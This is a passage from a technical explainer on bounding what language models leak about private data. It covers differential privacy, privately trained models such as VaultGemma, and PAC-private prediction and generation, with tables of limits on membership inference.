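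*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) lowers the limit to ε² nats when ε is below 1, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) lowers it further, to ε²/2 nats. The table gives the lowest of these limits in bits. The last column is for membership inference, guessing whether a particular record was in the data, when a fair coin toss determined its inclusion.

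| ε | Most that can leak about one record (bits) | Highest chance of guessing membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 11.5 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow a release to give away most of a random four-digit code in one record.

The limit is on I(S;X|K), so it covers only what the release adds for someone who already knows every other record. I(S;X) can be larger, but only if the records are related. In an example from Cuff and Yu, every record in a large database contains the same random bit, and the program releases the average with a little noise. Someone who knows the other records learns nothing new, but someone who knows none of them learns almost the whole bit. For a group of *k* records, the guarantee weakens from ε to *k* × ε.

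Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which lets the probability of any set of releases exceed the e^ε limit by a small amount δ. A program that publishes a record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, meets this definition even with ε = 0. It leaks δ × H(S), so the limit depends on the size of the record. For the whole database, *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that the looser version gives no useful limit on mutual information, even when δ is tiny.

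### Private training and private answering

A provider can add the noise while training the model or while answering questions, and the two choices lead to very different totals.

In private training, the provider limits how far each training example can move the model's weights and adds noise at every step. This limits how much the weights can leak about any one training record. The answers depend on the record only through the weights, so by the data processing inequality, the transcript can't leak more about it than the weights do, however many questions the adversary asks. The limit holds even against someone who steals the weights.

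Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with 1 billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence. If a sequence is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, an attacker can guess which with at most about 88% accuracy, however long the conversation.

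The noise that provides this protection makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), notes that the model is still less useful than models trained without the noise. On several benchmarks it performs about as well as the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

Private training also affects accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products too new to be in its original training data. They then had it write articles on those products and checked the claims against the originals. The originals supported 32.9% of the claims before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with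 ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. Fine-tuning with ε = 8 therefore produced no measurable gain. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

In theory, privacy can hinder learning much less. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, for two basic language-learning tasks, (ε, δ)-differential privacy need not slow the rate at which a learner improves with more data. That result concerns idealized learners, so it is of little use for predicting how much privacy would hinder the training of a particular model.

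Repeated text gets weaker protection, because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Google's developers tested about a million random samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in a public text collection. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a similar model trained without privacy. This is consistent with the guarantee, because with five copies ε = 2 becomes ε = 10, which is almost no protection.

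Private training doesn't protect a secret in the context. If a developer puts a four-digit code in VaultGemma's system prompt, the model can repeat it in its first answer. This would leak all 13.29 bits without violating the privacy guarantee, because the weights don't depend on the code.

With private answering, the provider trains the model in the ordinary way, hides the weights and adds noise to each answer. Now every answer uses up some of a budget. The earlier limit of T × C applies again, with a budget of *b* nats per answer in place of the capacity:

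I(S;X) ≤ b × T.

The provider chooses the per-answer limit *b*, so it doesn't have to work out the capacity of an existing model. But each answer has to stay within *b* given everything before it. A model that reports a coin toss R and then S XOR R would pass a test of each answer alone and still reveal the secret bit S. The provider also has to stop answering, or switch to a model that has never seen the private data, when the total budget runs out.

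### Empty replies at random

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind for language models. Their concern was dangerous knowledge, so the secret is the answer to a forbidden question. Their measure, expected impermissible information leakage, is the average over transcripts x of

Σ P(a | x) × log [P(a | x) / P(a)], summed over the forbidden answers a only.

Mutual information has the same form as Glukhov and colleagues' measure but includes a term for every possible answer. It therefore counts a leak even when the adversary becomes certain of a harmless answer, which they see no reason to prevent. If the adversary updates its beliefs correctly, no term is negative on average, so a limit on mutual information also limits their measure.

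To enforce a limit of ε per answer, the provider finds L, the most that any answer could leak. It returns the model's real answer with probability ε/L and an empty reply otherwise. If L is 1 bit and the limit is 0.01 bits, 99% of replies are empty. Honest users get empty replies at the same rate, so the model keeps only 1% of its usefulness wherever the rule applies.

If each answer leaks at most ε, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, but a chatbot's answers may not be. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence meeting the limit restricts what honest users can learn. Users lose least when their questions have little to do with the forbidden one, or when the answers make people more confident of harmless conclusions.

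The scheme is more useful as an illustration than as a product. L is a maximum over all queries and all the priors under consideration, so it is as hard to calculate for a language model as capacity. The scheme also gives real answers in full when it gives them at all. Its average leakage is low because it rarely discloses anything, as with the assistant that states its key in 1% of conversations, and a patient adversary can keep asking.

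### Noise where the answers differ

Later methods add noise only to the extent that an answer depends on the secret. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced in 2023, starts from a known prior over the possible secrets. The provider computes the answer for each secret, or for a sample of them, and measures how much the answers vary.

Suppose the answer is a single number whose variance across the possible secrets is λ. To limit the leakage to *b* nats, the provider adds random noise from a normal distribution with variance λ/(2*b*). The leakage can't exceed ½ × ln(1 + signal variance/noise variance), which here is ½ × ln(1 + 2*b*) and therefore at most *b*. If the answer is the same under every secret, λ is zero and the provider adds no noise. Differential privacy instead sets the noise by the largest change in the answer that any record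 could cause in any dataset, which nobody can calculate exactly for a typical neural network.

The adversary's probabilities change during the conversation, so the amount of noise needed for the same protection changes too. Suppose the question is whether a random four-digit code is 4071, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Under the original prior, the variance of the answer is about 0.0001. If earlier answers have raised the probability of 4071 to 1/2, the variance is 0.25, and the same protection requires noise with about 2,500 times the variance. A provider who kept using the original prior would add far too little noise.

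In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) solved this by having the provider track the posterior of a perfectly informed adversary and recalculate the noise before every answer. Each term in the chain rule is then at most *b*, even if the adversary adapts its questions. Earlier methods for a fixed secret either gave a limit that grew with the square of the number of answers or needed as much noise as differential privacy.

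They tested the method on classifiers for images, text and tables. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the noisy answers were right 87.79% of the time with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer. To avoid using more of the budget with every query, they labeled public images with 210,000 noisy answers and trained a new model on those labels. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy, and anyone can query it without limit, because everything it reveals about the private data comes from labels already counted against the budget.

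### One real version among 128

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. Their private data was 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted strings. They made 128 overlapping selections from these 2,064 records, with each record in exactly 64 selections. They trained a small add-on to GPT-2-small, a public model with 124 million parameters, on each selection. One of the 128 versions is chosen at random as the real one, and its identity is the secret S, so H(S) is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. The adversary may know every record and all 128 versions, but not which version is real.

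The service writes one token at a time:

1. The public model picks 200 candidate tokens, and each of the 128 versions votes for one.
2. The provider measures how the votes split, giving each version its current posterior probability as a weight, and sets the noise from that split.
3. It adds the noise to the real version's vote and releases the highest-scoring of the tokens that received votes.
4. It updates the posterior and adds the token to the text for the next round.

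When all the versions agree, the token reveals nothing about which version is real, and the provider adds no noise. This happened at 83.4% of positions in a test on unseen text. For more varied writing, the versions can sample their votes using the same public random numbers. With separate random numbers, chance alone would make them disagree, and the provider would add unnecessary noise.

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. Each released token becomes part of the next query, but the query adds no leakage of its own. The noisy scores leak at most *b* nats per token, and the user sees only the token computed from them, which can leak no more than they do. So T tokens leak at most *b* × T nats. Because T counts tokens rather than questions, the bound for a 500-token answer is 500 times the bound for a single token.

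### From nats to an attacker's chances

With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, a million tokens leak at most

2⁻³² × 1,000,000 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

Pinsker's inequality, used earlier to show how little a small leak can help an adversary, turns this into a limit on any attack. Let *q* be the best success rate without the transcript and *p* the rate with it. Imagine giving the adversary a transcript generated from an unrelated, randomly drawn secret. The adversary could then succeed at most a fraction *q* of the time. The divergence between the real and imaginary situations, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is exactly I(S;X). Looking only at whether the attack succeeds can't increase it, so

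p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(S;X).

Pinsker's inequality states that the left-hand side is at least 2(p − q)². The two expressions are both zero, with zero slope, at p = q. The left-hand side also curves upward at least as fast, because its second derivative in *p* is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4. Hence

p ≤ q + √(I(S;X)/2), with I(S;X) in nats.

Each record is in half of the versions, so *q* is 50% for membership inference. The square root of 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.0108, so the adversary is right at most 51.08% of the time. The exact form of the inequality limits the adversary's chance of naming the real version to 0.98%, compared with 0.78% for a blind guess.

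Zhu and colleagues calculated the limits on membership inference for other budgets, and the same figures apply here.

| Budget per token (nats) | After 100 tokens | After 10,000 tokens | After 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 52.8% | 76.9% | 100% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 50.17% | 51.73% | 67.0% |
| 2⁻³² | 50.01% | 50.11% | 51.08% |

A million tokens is not many for a public service. The test system wrote 33 tokens a second on one graphics processor, so it would generate a million in a little over eight hours. The count must also include the tokens generated for all users.

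### What the budget costs and what actually leaks

Privacy protection reduced the benefit GPT-2-small got from the private data by about a quarter. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.16% of the time, and a version trained on all the articles did so 43.92% of the time. The private service was correct 42.44% of the time, keeping 74% of the gain. With sampled votes, it kept 84%. Most of the loss came from training each version on only half the data, and the noise lowered accuracy by just 0.37 percentage points.

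Accuracy hardly changed between budgets of 2⁻⁴ and 2⁻³², although the noise grew more than ten-thousandfold. At the strictest budgets, the service picks almost at random among the tokens that received votes. This barely lowers accuracy because the versions usually agree, and because the majority is often wrong when they don't. Even when the correct token had received a vote, the majority chose it only 52% of the time. The result may not hold for models stronger than GPT-2-small, because their majorities might be right far more often and noise would then reduce accuracy more. Running 128 versions made the service five times slower than a single model.

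Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their method with PMixED, an earlier system that provides differential privacy by moving its predictions towards those of a public model. With both set to the same limit on membership inference, their method kept 98% of the accuracy gain it had without noise, at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. However, differential privacy is the stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on a known prior.

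With only 128 possible secrets, the researchers could also estimate the actual leakage without training a decoder. The provider already tracks the exact posterior, so

I(S;X) = ln 128 − average entropy of the final posterior,

where X includes the provider's internal noisy scores as well as the released text. They ran 100 sessions of 4,096 tokens at each of three budgets. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the proof allows 0.0625 nats, and the estimate was 0.0108, or 17.3%. The share was between 17% and 19% at every budget and length they tried.

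The likely reason is that the provider counts the full *b* for every token, including those on which all the versions agree and nothing leaks. In a separate test with the same kind of sampling, the versions disagreed on about 17% of tokens. But the provider can't safely use that result to promise six times as many tokens, because an adversary could look for prompts that make the versions disagree, and the proof covers that adversary only if every token is counted at the full *b*.

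### A memorized string that still came out

The researchers used the planted strings to test what the guarantee protects. None of the versions learned to produce the strings in ordinary training, so for a given string, the researchers made the 64 versions trained on it always vote for its next token, while the other 64 voted as usual. They then recorded how often the service released that token in 2,000 trials.

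Without noise, the service released the token when the real version had the string in its data and almost never otherwise, so the output revealed membership nearly perfectly. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, the service released the token 49% to 51% of the time when the real version had the string and 51% of the time when it didn't. An observer could learn nothing measurable about membership, but the memorized token still appeared in about half the trials.

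The even split of the votes explains both results. The noise was so large that the service in effect chose at random between the memorized token and its rival, whichever version was real. The low number applies only to the secret S, which was the identity of the real version. The content of the records was not part of S, and the proof assumes that the adversary already knows the text of every record.

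If the memorized text were a random four-digit code that the adversary didn't know, a service that printed it half the time, and something unrelated otherwise, would leak 6.6 bits about the code but almost nothing about S. Restricting the service to the public model's 200 candidates blocks any token outside that list, but it can't block a code made of ordinary digits.

To protect a code in the model's context, the provider would have to treat the code itself as the secret. With a four-digit code, this would mean running the model with each of the 10,000 possible codes at every token and adding noise wherever the answers differ. The noise would be heaviest when an authorized user asks for the code, because all 10,000 answers to that question differ.
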